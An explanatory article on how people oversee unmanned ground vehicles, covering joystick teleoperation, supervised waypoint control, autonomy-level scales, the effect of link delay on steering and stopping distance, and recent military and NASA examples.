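# Human oversight of unmanned ground vehicles: supervised control, manual control and joystick takeover

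## Unmanned ground vehicles and the ways people control them

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a ground vehicle with nobody on board. A person can drive it remotely, its own software can drive it, or the two can share the driving. In 1904 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo tested a radio control system on a tricycle at a range of 20 to 30 metres. In the Second World War, German troops used a cable to steer the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle carrying 60 kg of explosive. The first UGV that could find its own way on and off roads at a useful speed was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which the US defence research agency DARPA demonstrated around 1985.

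Apart from the chassis and power source, a UGV system has four main parts. Sensors such as cameras, laser rangefinders, satellite positioning and wheel odometers measure the surroundings and the vehicle's own motion. An onboard computer processes these measurements and, on many vehicles, also runs the autonomy software, which locates the vehicle, plans a path and issues driving commands. A radio link, or sometimes an optical fibre, carries video and status reports to the operator and commands to the vehicle. The operator control unit consists of the screen, joystick and radio that a person uses to command the vehicle. A basic bomb-disposal robot has all of these except the autonomy software.

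UGVs are mostly used for jobs that might kill a person. US forces in Iraq had about 150 ground robots in 2004 and about 5,000 a year later, largely because of roadside bombs. Rescuers used UGVs to look for survivors in the ruins of the World Trade Center, and after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, crews used them to map areas too radioactive to enter. Militarnyi's *Rovertech Develops Next-Generation ZMIY Firefighter 2.0 UGV for Firefighting and Casualty Evacuation* (2026) describes a Ukrainian machine that puts out fires and evacuates the wounded. Szondy's *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (2026) reports that the British Army took two tracked Gereon vehicles to an exercise in Kenya for reconnaissance and connected them directly to its digital targeting network for the first time.

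Carrying cargo is the simplest use of a UGV and a good one for studying control, because no weapon is involved. For example, a one-tonne cargo UGV might have to deliver supplies along a 600-metre route of waypoints, which are map positions that the vehicle must reach or pass through. One operator watches over a radio link with a total delay of 0.3 seconds. This delay is the time a picture takes to reach the screen plus the time a command takes to reach the motors, and it excludes the operator's reaction time. At 2 metres per second, between a fast walk and a jog, the trip takes five minutes, and the vehicle travels 0.6 metres during the delay alone.

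The operator can run this trip in two ways. In manual control, also called teleoperation, the operator continuously sets speed and steering with a joystick. In supervised control, the operator sets waypoints or goals and monitors the vehicle as it drives itself.

The example is invented but resembles real vehicles. The ULTRA, made by the Seattle company Overland AI, weighs 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) and carries about 1,000 pounds, according to Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*. Real cargo vehicles also offer both modes. The U.S. Army has described a joint demonstration with Britain in which a six-vehicle convoy hauled bulk supplies and a smaller vehicle, the Multi-Utility Tactical Transport, demonstrated the last stretch of delivery to the troops. It used waypoint navigation and teleoperation.

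### Trading control and sharing it

MIT engineers who built remotely operated undersea manipulators in the late 1970s distinguished between trading control and sharing it, a distinction still central to the field. A person and a computer trade control when one hands a task over completely to the other, and share control when both work on the same task at the same time.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the cargo vehicle's path at 400 metres. Under traded control, the software drives up to the tree, the operator steers around it with the joystick, and the software then resumes driving. Exactly one of them has control authority at any moment, meaning the right to have its driving commands executed. Under shared control, the operator pushes the joystick forward and a little left, the software steers further left to clear the branches, and the motors receive a blend of the two commands.

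Under traded control, a good deal can go wrong during the handover, but everyone can know who is driving before and after it. Shared control avoids the abrupt handover, but the operator may be unable to tell how much of the vehicle's motion comes from the joystick. An investigator reading the logs after a collision may have the same trouble.

Real vehicles do not always fit neatly on one side of the MIT distinction. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how operators and robots judge terrain, distinguishes direct teleoperation, safeguarded teleoperation, shared-control teleoperation and supervised autonomy. It treats them as points on a continuum and notes that working systems often combine them. Safeguarded teleoperation is hard to classify because the operator drives, but the software can block a command that would cause a crash.

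Feng and colleagues also explain why the operator and the robot disagree. The operator judges a slope from an incomplete and delayed view, drawing on experience and a personal tolerance for risk. The robot bases its estimate on onboard sensors and a model of what its wheels can climb. Either can be wrong about the same patch of ground, and better sensors on the vehicle will not resolve the disagreement if the operator can't see what they measured.

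### Watching, stopping and driving

"Human oversight" of a vehicle can mean the ability to watch it, to stop it, or to drive it. People conflate these three abilities, which require quite different equipment.

An operator watching an unmanned ground vehicle needs a working stream of video and status reports from it. Stopping the vehicle takes one short message to it, which a separate radio can carry even after the video has failed. An emergency stop halts the vehicle and keeps it halted until someone deliberately resets it, and need not involve the driving software. Driving is far more demanding because it needs both directions of the link, a short delay, a joystick, and an operator with situation awareness, which means knowing where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and what it is about to do.

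A soldier beside the track with a stop button can halt the cargo vehicle but cannot steer it around a tree. A commander at headquarters who receives a copy of the video can see the vehicle heading for a ditch but cannot intervene. An operator whose video froze two seconds ago can still control the vehicle with the joystick, but would be wiser to use it only to stop.

The MIT manipulator already had separate controls for stopping and for taking over. While the computer was executing a string of commands, the operator could take over at once by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button, which halted all movement until the operator signalled what to do next. Both actions are overrides, meaning any human action that stops or replaces what the autonomy is doing, including giving it a new goal. A stop is the easiest override to build and usually the safest to use, but it leaves a vehicle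 carrying a tonne of cargo wherever it happens to be, which may be the worst place for it if that is a railway crossing or a road under drone attack.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers and officials often summarize how people control a vehicle with a single number, called a level of autonomy. This custom goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people and computers can jointly run undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Its ten-level scale runs from full human decision-making at level 1 to full computer decision-making at level 10. Most people now quote the wording from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

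At level 1 the operator gets no help in choosing a way around the fallen tree. At level 2 the computer lists every possible way around, at level 3 it narrows the list, and at level 4 it suggests one, say the left side. At level 5 it goes left once the operator approves. At level 6 it announces that it will go left, and does so unless the operator vetoes the plan within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it reports only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without regard to the operator.

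This scale describes decisions, and it works best for those that are over quickly. At level 6, the operator can veto an action only before the vehicle moves. UGV operators also ordinarily intervene during a movement. For example, an operator may let the vehicle start around the tree, dislike the angle and take over with the joystick halfway. The scale has no obvious level for this.

A bigger difficulty is that a vehicle does several jobs at once. On the cargo run, the autonomy controls speed and steering without the operator's approval, which is roughly level 7. The operator drew the route by hand, which is level 1. The cargo bay might open only when the operator approves, which is level 5. No single level describes the whole vehicle, and an average would be meaningless. If the operator takes the joystick, steering drops to level 1 while the cargo bay stays at level 5.

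The best-known scale for road vehicles, the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, avoids the problem by leaving out most of what the vehicle does. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) points out that the levels concern only speed and steering. They therefore don't indicate who picks a car's route, and if applied to a UGV, they would not cover its payload.

One fix is to assign a level to each function separately. Parasuraman and colleagues had already asked which functions to automate and to what extent, and they split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) also notes that each task can have its own level. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) takes the same approach to in-car assistants. It uses five levels, with user approval at level 2 and a user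 veto at level 3, and pairs them with twelve characteristics of the function, including safety risk, loss of privacy and the chance of embarrassing the user.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, wanted a more drastic change. It published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in July 2012, and a briefing by the board recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework for autonomous systems instead. The board objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. That objection is fair when a single number describes a whole vehicle, but it is weaker when a level applies to one function, because "the cargo bay opens only on approval" describes how the two work together.

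### How people control ground robots in late 2026

Ukraine uses unmanned ground vehicles heavily. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026, or more than 800 a day. Ukrainian factories are building the machines by the tens of thousands, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Russian drones defeated that 28-robot assault.

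An attack without soldiers on the ground still needs human operators. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, makes this point about a battle near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, when Ukraine sent in dozens of ground vehicles and small attack drones. It was one of the more significant robotic attacks of the war.

In late November, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a ground robot on the Ukrainian front had driven almost 20 kilometres with no one steering. The troops had scanned the route in three dimensions beforehand, and while the software drove, the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones. Freeing the crew to watch for such threats is the main attraction of supervised control. The run is good evidence for this benefit on a route already mapped, but weaker evidence for it on unfamiliar ground.

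A longer run followed a few days later, lasting 17 hours on a front-line route. The manufacturer, Tencore, described it as the first operation of its kind in the world. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, cautions that in an interview published on 11 November the company had called its first combat mission, run in the summer, only "maybe" the world's first, and had not named a unit.

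The United States has fewer such vehicles in action, but the ones it is buying are more autonomous. In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded Overland AI a $20 million production contract for autonomous ground vehicles. Seck reports that it covers "about a dozen" vehicles, with delivery in about nine months, which would be around March 2027. The Marines will first use them to resupply a mobile air-defence unit. The company would not confirm the model, although its announcements showed the ULTRA.

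Soldiers have already tried the ULTRA in supervised control. *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials* (Mackenzie, 2025) describes 15 missions that troops from four US Army brigades ran from start to finish, using two ULTRAs and the company's planning software.

In DARPA's latest test, one operator was in charge of four vehicles, too many to drive by joystick at once. The vehicles came from RACER, a programme for fast off-road autonomy whose larger machines weigh 12 tons, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes the test, which took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. One vehicle climbed a hill using satellite imagery, detected a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated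 rocket then struck a target about 300 yards away.

*美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, quotes DARPA's Jason Gregory as saying that the robots moved and detected targets by themselves but would not fire until a human gave the order. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that the operator had to approve any engagement. On the ten-step scale, the driving ranked near the top and the weapon no higher than level 5. An operator can have authority over the weapon without authority over the driving, or the reverse. DARPA planned another round of tests for December to find out what soldiers think of the system.

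Most driving is probably still manual, and in Ukraine probably nearly all of it. There seems to be no public count of kilometres driven by joystick and by software, so this is an inference from the fact that self-driven missions still make news. Hartman, Philips and Panter (2026), in *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines*, say that ground autonomy lagged well behind autonomy in the air for years and that the gap is only starting to close. Even if Ukrainian units ran 250 self-driven missions a month, more than a hundred times the two that made headlines, those would be only one in every hundred missions.

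## Manual control: driving with a joystick

An operator driving by joystick is part of the vehicle's steering control loop. The operator moves the stick, the wheels turn, the camera films the result, and the operator watches the video and corrects. Each step takes time and some lose information, which causes most of the difficulty of remote driving.

### From the thumb to the wheels

A joystick measures how far its stick leans forward or back and left or right. Many robots process these readings with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of robot software. Its *joy* program reads each axis as a number from −1 to 1, with 0 at the centre. By default, the program treats the first 5% of travel as zero. Without this dead zone, a worn stick that no longer springs back exactly to the centre would make the vehicle creep. While the stick stays still, the program repeats its last reading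 20 times a second so that the vehicle keeps receiving commands.

A second program, ROS's *teleop_twist_joy*, multiplies the readings by fixed factors to get a forward speed, v, and a turn rate, w. By default, the operator must also hold down an enable button, which acts as a simple dead-man switch. With the default factor of 0.5, pushing the stick all the way forward gives a speed of 0.5 m/s. On the cargo vehicle, a factor of 2 would give a top speed of 2 m/s, and moving the stick a tenth of its travel would change the speed by 0.2 m/s. With a factor of 5, the same movement would change the speed by 0.5 m/s, making it much harder to approach a doorway slowly.

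The axis used for steering can also affect the operator's comfort. Clearpath Robotics, a UGV maker, uses the left stick's vertical axis for forward speed and its horizontal axis for turning. Operators of a simulated NASA moon rover had to twist the joystick to turn. Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* that several got sore hands and most wanted to steer by tilting the stick sideways instead.

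The radio then carries v and w to the vehicle, where a computer converts them into wheel speeds. Suppose the cargo vehicle has differential drive, which means that it steers by running the wheels on one side faster than those on the other, much as a tank does. e-Yantra's *Differential Drive Kinematics* gives the standard formulas:

left wheel speed = v − wL/2

right wheel speed = v + wL/2

Here L is the distance between the left and right wheels, and a positive w means a turn to the left. Each wheel is L/2 from the vehicle's centreline, so turning at rate w adds wL/2 to the speed of the outer wheel and subtracts the same amount from the inner one.

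For example, suppose L is 1.2 metres, and the stick commands 2 m/s when pushed fully forward and a turn of 1 radian (57 degrees) per second when pushed fully to one side. If the operator pushes it 75% forward and 40% to the left, v is 1.5 m/s, w is 0.4 radians per second, and wL/2 is 0.24 m/s. The left wheels should then run at 1.26 m/s and the right wheels at 1.74 m/s, which takes the vehicle around a circle of radius v/w, or 3.75 metres.

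*Motion Control*, which documents a robot called UiAbot, divides each wheel's linear speed by its radius as the last conversion, giving the rotation rate. If the wheels have a radius of 0.3 metres, the left ones must turn at 4.2 radians per second (about 40 revolutions per minute) and the right ones at 5.8 (about 55). The motor controller then adjusts the current until the wheels reach those rates.

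A joystick command can require wheel speeds that the motors cannot reach. Full forward and full left would require 2.6 m/s from the right wheels. If they can manage only 2 m/s, the software can cap their speed there and leave the left wheels at 1.4 m/s, but the vehicle then follows a circle of 3.4 metres instead of the 2 metres the operator commanded. The software can also scale both sides down together, which keeps the curve but reduces the vehicle's speed. In *Priority-based Teleoperation System for Differential-drive Mobile Robots*, Lee objects to both common remedies because limiting the speed makes the robot oscillate when the stick is near the edge of its range, and simple scaling wastes some of the robot's top speed.

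Sudden stick movements are another problem because *teleop_twist_joy* does not smooth them. ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, which computes the wheel commands on the vehicle, can limit acceleration, and it automatically stops the vehicle if it no longer receives commands. Gentle acceleration protects a tonne of cargo but makes the vehicle slower to respond.

The formulas assume that the wheels grip. On mud, the wheels can turn at the commanded rate while the vehicle slides off course. The operator has to notice the slide on the screen and steer against it.

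### From the camera to the eye

On the return path, the camera takes a picture, an encoder compresses it, the radio transmits it, and the operator's computer decompresses it for the screen. Compression is hard to avoid because uncompressed colour video of 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second needs about 660 megabits per second, far more than most field radios can carry. Encoders cut most of this data by sending mainly what has changed since the previous picture and by discarding fine texture. Losing that texture makes it harder for a driver to tell firm soil from mud.

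Video often takes longer to reach the operator than commands take to reach the vehicle. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes a one-tenth-scale vehicle on a real wireless network, with a delay of about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and about 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator. The total delay of about 0.4 seconds is slightly longer than the cargo vehicle's 0.3 seconds.

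Some published delay figures cover only the fast part of the control loop. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) reports a median round trip of 9 milliseconds for a robot command. This figure excludes the full delay between the camera and the participant's eye, which the experimenters did not measure. A simple way to measure it is to point the robot's camera at a running stopwatch and photograph the stopwatch and the operator's screen together. The difference between the two times shown in the photo is the video delay.

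Faster computers may not help much. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on work with robot arms, advises engineers to first reduce the largest sources of delay, which are signal filtering, the robot's slowness to move, and the video. The 0.3 seconds does not include the time a loaded one-tonne vehicle takes to speed up or turn after the command reaches its motors.

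### How delay spoils steering

Suppose the cargo vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s and has drifted to the right. The operator steers left at 0.4 radians per second, sees the vehicle line up with the track, and centres the stick. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the vehicle keeps turning for another 0.3 seconds, because the picture was old and the new command takes time to arrive. The vehicle turns about 7 degrees too far, which puts it 1.2 metres off line after another 10 metres. The operator then steers right and overshoots the other way. An impatient operator overshoots further by pushing the stick harder when the first push seems to do nothing.

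*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes a simulation in which people moved a robot arm to targets 2, 4 and 8 centimetres in size. When there was a delay, they overshot the target, waited for the picture to catch up, and reversed. Cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds helped little.

Human clumsiness only partly explains why driving gets worse with network delay. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) added delay between a simulated vehicle and software that used a camera to keep it in lane, and the software's performance also got worse as the delay grew. Any controller that acts on old information is liable to correct an error it has already corrected.

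An operator can escape the cycle by driving more slowly, or by moving and waiting. In the move-and-wait pattern, the operator gives a short command, lets the vehicle stop, and waits until the screen shows the result before giving the next one. The operator always decides using an up-to-date picture, but driving this way takes much longer. Most people would slow down if the delay were 0.3 seconds, but stopping to look becomes attractive when it is several seconds.

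*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the short delays typical of a local radio link. Ten people drove a simulated robot along a route by joystick while the experimenters delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. Both effects first became significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Electrical recordings of brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that the drivers were working harder before their driving visibly worsened.

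The cargo vehicle's delay is therefore about where driving became measurably worse. The exact thresholds are less reliable, because the participants had a mean age of 23 and had practised only without delay, and a group of ten is too small to rule out a modest loss of performance below 200 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues found no significant further slowing between 400 and 500 milliseconds and propose 400 as the longest acceptable delay, but the absence of a significant difference among ten people is weak support for that limit.

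Litaker and colleagues studied a much longer delay in NASA's simulated moon rover. In April 2023, eight operators drove it with no delay and with a delay of 4 seconds. The delay cut their average speed from 3.24 to 2.56 km/h. They used the brake 453 times without the delay and 3,873 times with it, and five of the eight adopted a start-and-stop style. The rover stood still for about a third of the average run with the delay, compared with less than a fifth without it.

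However, they hit 861 rocks without delay and 959 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The delay mostly made driving take more time and effort, and the operators' ratings of their workload rose from 54 to 68 on a 100-point scale. That trade-off is reasonable when the vehicle can go slowly, but a vehicle on a supply run under drone attack often can't.

A second NASA study in August 2023 tested delays of 6 and 8 seconds, at which average speeds were 2.03 and 1.76 km/h. Operators had about three hours of training for each delay, compared with roughly half an hour in the April study. They also had a display that predicted the rover's path. They tended to set a slow cruise speed instead of constantly stopping, and with the 8-second delay they planned turns about 12 seconds ahead. They rated the workload at 8 seconds as 54, the same as the April group's rating with no delay.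 The routes and tools differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that practice and a good display can make up for much of the delay, though not all of it. On one 8-second run, an operator overshot a turn in a crater field and left the rover stuck on a crater's rim.

### Stopping distance

Delay also lengthens the distance that a vehicle needs to stop. Three things happen between a hazard appearing in front of the camera and the vehicle coming to rest. The system delay passes, the operator reacts, and the brakes work. During the first two the vehicle carries on at its original speed, v, so it covers v multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the delay. With steady braking at a deceleration a, it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. Altogether:

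stopping distance = v(reaction time + delay) + v²/2a

With a reaction time of 1 second, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the cargo vehicle needs these distances:

| Speed | Reaction | Delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.0 m | 0.3 m | 0.25 m | 1.55 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 3 m/s | 3.0 m | 0.9 m | 2.25 m | 6.15 m |
| 5 m/s | 5.0 m | 1.5 m | 6.25 m | 12.75 m |

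Increasing the speed from 2 to 5 m/s, a factor of 2.5, multiplies the stopping distance by about 3.5, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 m/s, the vehicle covers more than half of its stopping distance during the operator's reaction time, and a better radio would shorten the total by at most 0.6 metres.

The formula also gives a speed limit for a given viewing distance. If the operator can recognise a ditch only 5 metres ahead, the cargo vehicle must go no faster than about 2.6 m/s. If the delay rises to a full second, the limit falls to 2 m/s. Operators who slow down on a bad link are therefore roughly following the formula. An operator distracted by a radio call may take 3 seconds to react instead of 1, which adds 4 metres at 2 m/s, far more than the delay adds.

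### What the camera leaves out

Even if the video arrived instantly, the operator would be worse informed than someone in the driving seat. In *Telesystems*, a set of lecture slides on robotics, Murphy (2019) describes the "keyhole effect", in which the operator tries to understand a place as if peering through a hole in a door. The operator can't see anything outside the frame unless somebody turns the camera.

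Depth perception is the most obvious loss. In a single camera's picture, a half-metre-high rock 5 metres away looks as tall as a metre-high rock 10 metres away. Experience, shadows and the vehicle's motion help the operator tell them apart, but not reliably. NASA's rover drivers found rock heights very deceptive in the low sunlight of the simulated lunar south pole, even without delay. They suggested adding a laser rangefinder to the camera view.

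The operator often cannot see the vehicle's own body either. If the cargo vehicle is 1.4 metres wide and the gap is 1.8 metres, it has 20 centimetres to spare on each side, and a forward camera may show neither side. The operator then lacks what Murphy calls exproprioception, the perception of where the robot's body is in relation to its surroundings. NASA's operators improvised a remedy by lining up the rover's fenders and rails with the gaps between rocks. This works only if the camera is high enough, or far enough back, to show part of the vehicle.

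Tilt is harder to spot because a camera bolted to the chassis tilts with the vehicle. When the vehicle leans 15 degrees on a bank and no horizon is visible, the ground ahead can look level. Slopes straight ahead also look flatter on a screen. One of NASA's operators therefore checked a roll-and-pitch indicator against a map of gradients.

An operator might mistake a slope for an ordinary stretch of track and badly underestimate the stopping distance. On a 10-degree descent, gravity cancels about 1.7 of the cargo vehicle's 2 m/s² of braking, so it would need more than 9 metres to stop from 2 m/s instead of 3.6.

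A driver sitting in the vehicle can feel it lean, drop a wheel into a hole or twitch sideways as the tyres begin to slide, usually before seeing it happen. NASA's operator at the 6-second delay missed feeling the terrain pull the vehicle around. Remote drivers can also get simulator sickness, because they see movement while their inner ear senses that they are sitting still.

### When the vehicle can cross but the driver struggles

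Engineers call ground traversable if a particular vehicle can cross it without being damaged or getting stuck. A bank that stops a small wheeled robot may be easy for a tracked one. Feng and colleagues argue that in remote driving, traversability also depends on the operator. Their term "tele-traversability" covers both whether the robot can physically make the crossing and whether the operator accepts it.

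The cargo vehicle can cross a grassy side slope at walking pace, but a remote driver may notice a slide too late to correct it well. If the tyres start to slip slightly halfway across, onboard sensors can detect this from vibrations in the chassis, but Feng and colleagues point out that an operator may overlook such subtle signs. The first visible sign might be the nose swinging downhill. The operator then needs a second to react, the link adds 0.3 seconds, and a hasty correction may overshoot. A driver on board, or software reading the sensors directly, could have corrected the slide while it was small.

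Operators can also miss hazards because their attention is divided. An operator who checks the route on the map isn't watching the video, and may miss a rut that is in plain view when they look back. Feng and colleagues describe drivers who look straight at a hazard without recognising it, and note that people under heavy workload rely on the most conspicuous cue. Novices tend to drive more conservatively when unsure, while experienced operators are better at predicting how the robot will behave on rough ground, so whether a bank is treated as passable may depend on who is driving.

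The survey proposes ways to measure this gap. One is the share of the robot's risk estimates that fall within what the operator would accept. If the robot rates ten stretches of a route and the operator would accept the risk on seven, the score is 0.7. Another compares the operator's and the robot's limits, such as the steepest slope each would attempt. Feng and colleagues have not tested these preliminary measures on drivers, so the usual size of the gap is unknown. Their reasoning is still persuasive, since the NASA operators complained of several of the same problems.

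An operator can reasonably detour around a passable bank if the screen doesn't show whether it is safe. A slip warning or tilt display might make the operator willing to cross it, without any change to the wheels or motor.

### What manual control does well

Manual control works best when nobody could have written the instructions beforehand. Murphy recommends remote operation for unstructured, non-repetitive tasks and for tasks that depend on hand-eye coordination. If the cargo vehicle comes to a fallen tree, its operator might nudge a branch aside, back up and try the other verge, or ask a nearby soldier to drag the tree away.

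Joystick control also suits the last few metres of a trip. Satellite positioning can easily be off by a metre or more, while a person can line up the cargo bay with a doorway by eye, moving forward slowly and stopping to look. Delay does little harm when the vehicle moves slowly and the joystick's sensitivity is reduced. Controlling a robotic arm is harder than positioning a vehicle. *Improving UGV teleoperation performance using novel visualization techniques and manual interfaces* (Vozar and Tilbury, 2012) reports that users had trouble relating mouse, keyboard and gamepad commands to the movements of a UGV's arm.

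People are also good at judging ambiguous objects. Feng and colleagues note that software relying on shape alone may classify a bush as an obstacle because it sticks up from the ground. An operator may see at once that the vehicle can push through it. A tarpaulin on the track could be rubbish, or cover a hole or a mine. The operator can move the camera, remember what was there yesterday, or ask someone, although none of this guarantees the right answer.

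Despite these strengths, manual driving requires constant attention. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 4 metres while its operator looks away for 2 seconds. Murphy lists fatigue and heavy demands on manpower among the persistent problems of remote operation. When NASA tried adding a second person to navigate and watch for nearby obstacles, the driver's workload fell, but the rover spent more time stopped while the pair planned, and it now took two people to operate.

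Manual control also needs a constant link. At 20 commands a second, the five-minute cargo run takes 6,000 commands, and the vehicle must send video back throughout. If the link drops for even 1 second, the vehicle either stops or drives up to 2 metres on an old command.

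## Supervised control: the robot drives between waypoints

On the cargo run, supervised control can replace 6,000 joystick commands with about a dozen waypoints, one every 50 metres. Software on the vehicle handles the driving between waypoints. The fast steering corrections no longer cross the radio link, so the link's 0.3-second delay hardly affects them.

### From the waypoint to the wheels

Operators usually place waypoints by clicking on a map or a camera picture. *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots* (Baker, Bridgwater and colleagues, 2020) describes a virtual-reality version built for a simulated robot. The operator points a hand controller at the ground, where a disk marks the spot, and pulls the trigger to confirm it. The robot's planned path then appears in the operator's view. While the robot drives, the operator can choose a new target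 or order a stop.

A robot has more room to take a bad route when waypoints are far apart, but placing them closer together makes it more likely that one will land on a rock the operator did not notice. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that human planners usually keep Mars waypoints within 100 metres of each other. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models placed the waypoints instead, for drives of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them.

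A global planner then looks for a route from one waypoint to the next. It divides a map into cells, gives each cell a penalty, and finds the chain of cells with the lowest total. Suppose a trail cell has a penalty of 0.1 and a brush cell has a penalty of 0.5. A detour along 20 trail cells totals 2 and a shortcut through 10 brush cells totals 5, so the planner takes the trail. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, trained a neural network to estimate such penalties from satellite pictures, aerial laser scans and 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks left by human drivers. In their system, the user gives only a final goal, and the global planner also generates the waypoints.

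The global map may be months old, so a local planner uses live sensor data to choose the speed and steering. Many off-road vehicles use model predictive path integral control. The software generates hundreds of slightly different driving sequences, predicts where each would take the vehicle, scores them, and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that compares 600 sequences, each looking 2 seconds ahead in steps of 0.02 seconds, which makes 60,000 predicted positions for every new command. At the cargo vehicle's speed of 2 m/s, a 2-second prediction covers 4 metres.

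For a full-size all-terrain vehicle, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, score each candidate path roughly as follows, with the lowest score winning:

score = cost of the ground crossed + penalty for speeding + K × distance left to the goal

A neural network trained on about four hours of expert driving estimates the cost and safe speed of each patch of ground. The penalty for speeding is practically infinite, so the planner rejects any path that breaks a speed limit. The parameter K sets how much rough ground the vehicle will cross to get closer to its goal. If K is too high, the vehicle pushes into thickets; if too low, it makes long detours around harmless bushes.

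Some vehicles have a separate controller that keeps them on the chosen path. In *Making the Milrem Themis UGV ready for autonomous operations*, Mathiassen, Baksaas and colleagues (2021) describe one for a tracked vehicle with a cargo bed. Their software draws a smooth curve through the waypoints and measures two errors: the vehicle's sideways distance from the curve, y, and the angle between its heading and the curve, θ. On a straight path at speed v, the commanded turn rate is

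w = −v cos²θ (0.1y + 0.7 tan θ)

At 1 m/s, a vehicle half a metre to the left of the line and parallel to it gets a command to turn right at 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second. As its nose swings right, the second term grows and cancels the turn when the vehicle is at about 4 degrees to the line. The vehicle eases back to the line instead of swinging across it. In a field test in 10 centimetres of wet snow, the vehicle started up to 2 metres off the line and its errors shrank towards zero. The last step, converting v and w into a speed for each side, is the same as for a joystick.

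### How fast each loop runs

These programs run at different rates. *ROS Navigation*, a set of university course notes, explains that the global planner usually runs at a low rate on a mostly static map, while the local planner adjusts the route using a changing map. Nav2's *Controller Server*, the manual for part of a free navigation package, lists a default controller rate of 20 times a second. Nature Robots' *MBF Parameters* gives an example for a small robot that replans its global route once a second. The last column below shows how far the cargo vehicle would travel between updates at 2 m/s.

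| Loop | Updates per second | Distance between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate (Rana and colleagues) | about 200 | 1 cm |
| Local planning and control (Rana and colleagues) | 30–50 | 4–7 cm |
| Controller (Nav2 default) | 20 | 10 cm |
| Elevation map (Rana and colleagues) | 10 | 20 cm |
| Terrain assessment (Triest and colleagues) | about 5 | 40 cm |
| Global route (Nature Robots example) | 1 | 2 m |

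The onboard control loops also have delays. The truck keeps moving while its computer processes a scan and chooses a command. Rana and colleagues found that the truck followed circles much more accurately once the software allowed for this delay.

An operator works on a scale of tens of seconds or minutes and makes the decisions that depend on the purpose of the trip, such as where to go, whether to go at all, and which risks are worth taking. For example, the operator might keep a routine delivery on the trail but send an urgent one across wet grass. The robot's sensors can measure the condition of the grass, but the operator judges whether the delivery is urgent enough to justify crossing it.

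### The supervisor's work

Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-level scale of automation, divided the supervisor's work into five functions in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). The supervisor plans, instructs the computer (Sheridan calls this teaching), monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result.

Before the cargo vehicle moves, the operator plans the trip by picking the unloading point, checking the age of the map, and perhaps choosing a tree line over an open road because of drones. The operator then teaches the vehicle the task by entering the waypoints, capping the speed at 2 m/s and setting what the vehicle should do if its way is blocked. Mathiassen and colleagues' waypoints include a heading, so the operator could also set which way the cargo bay faces on arrival. A waypoint on the wrong side of a fence is a teaching error,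 and the software will still try to reach it.

The operator spends most of the five-minute trip monitoring: comparing the video with the map, checking that the vehicle is making progress, and looking at the planned line ahead for anything odd. Interventions range from moving a waypoint or pausing the vehicle to taking the joystick. In Triest and colleagues' trials, the safety operator drove the vehicle past the obstacle and then let the autonomy resume.

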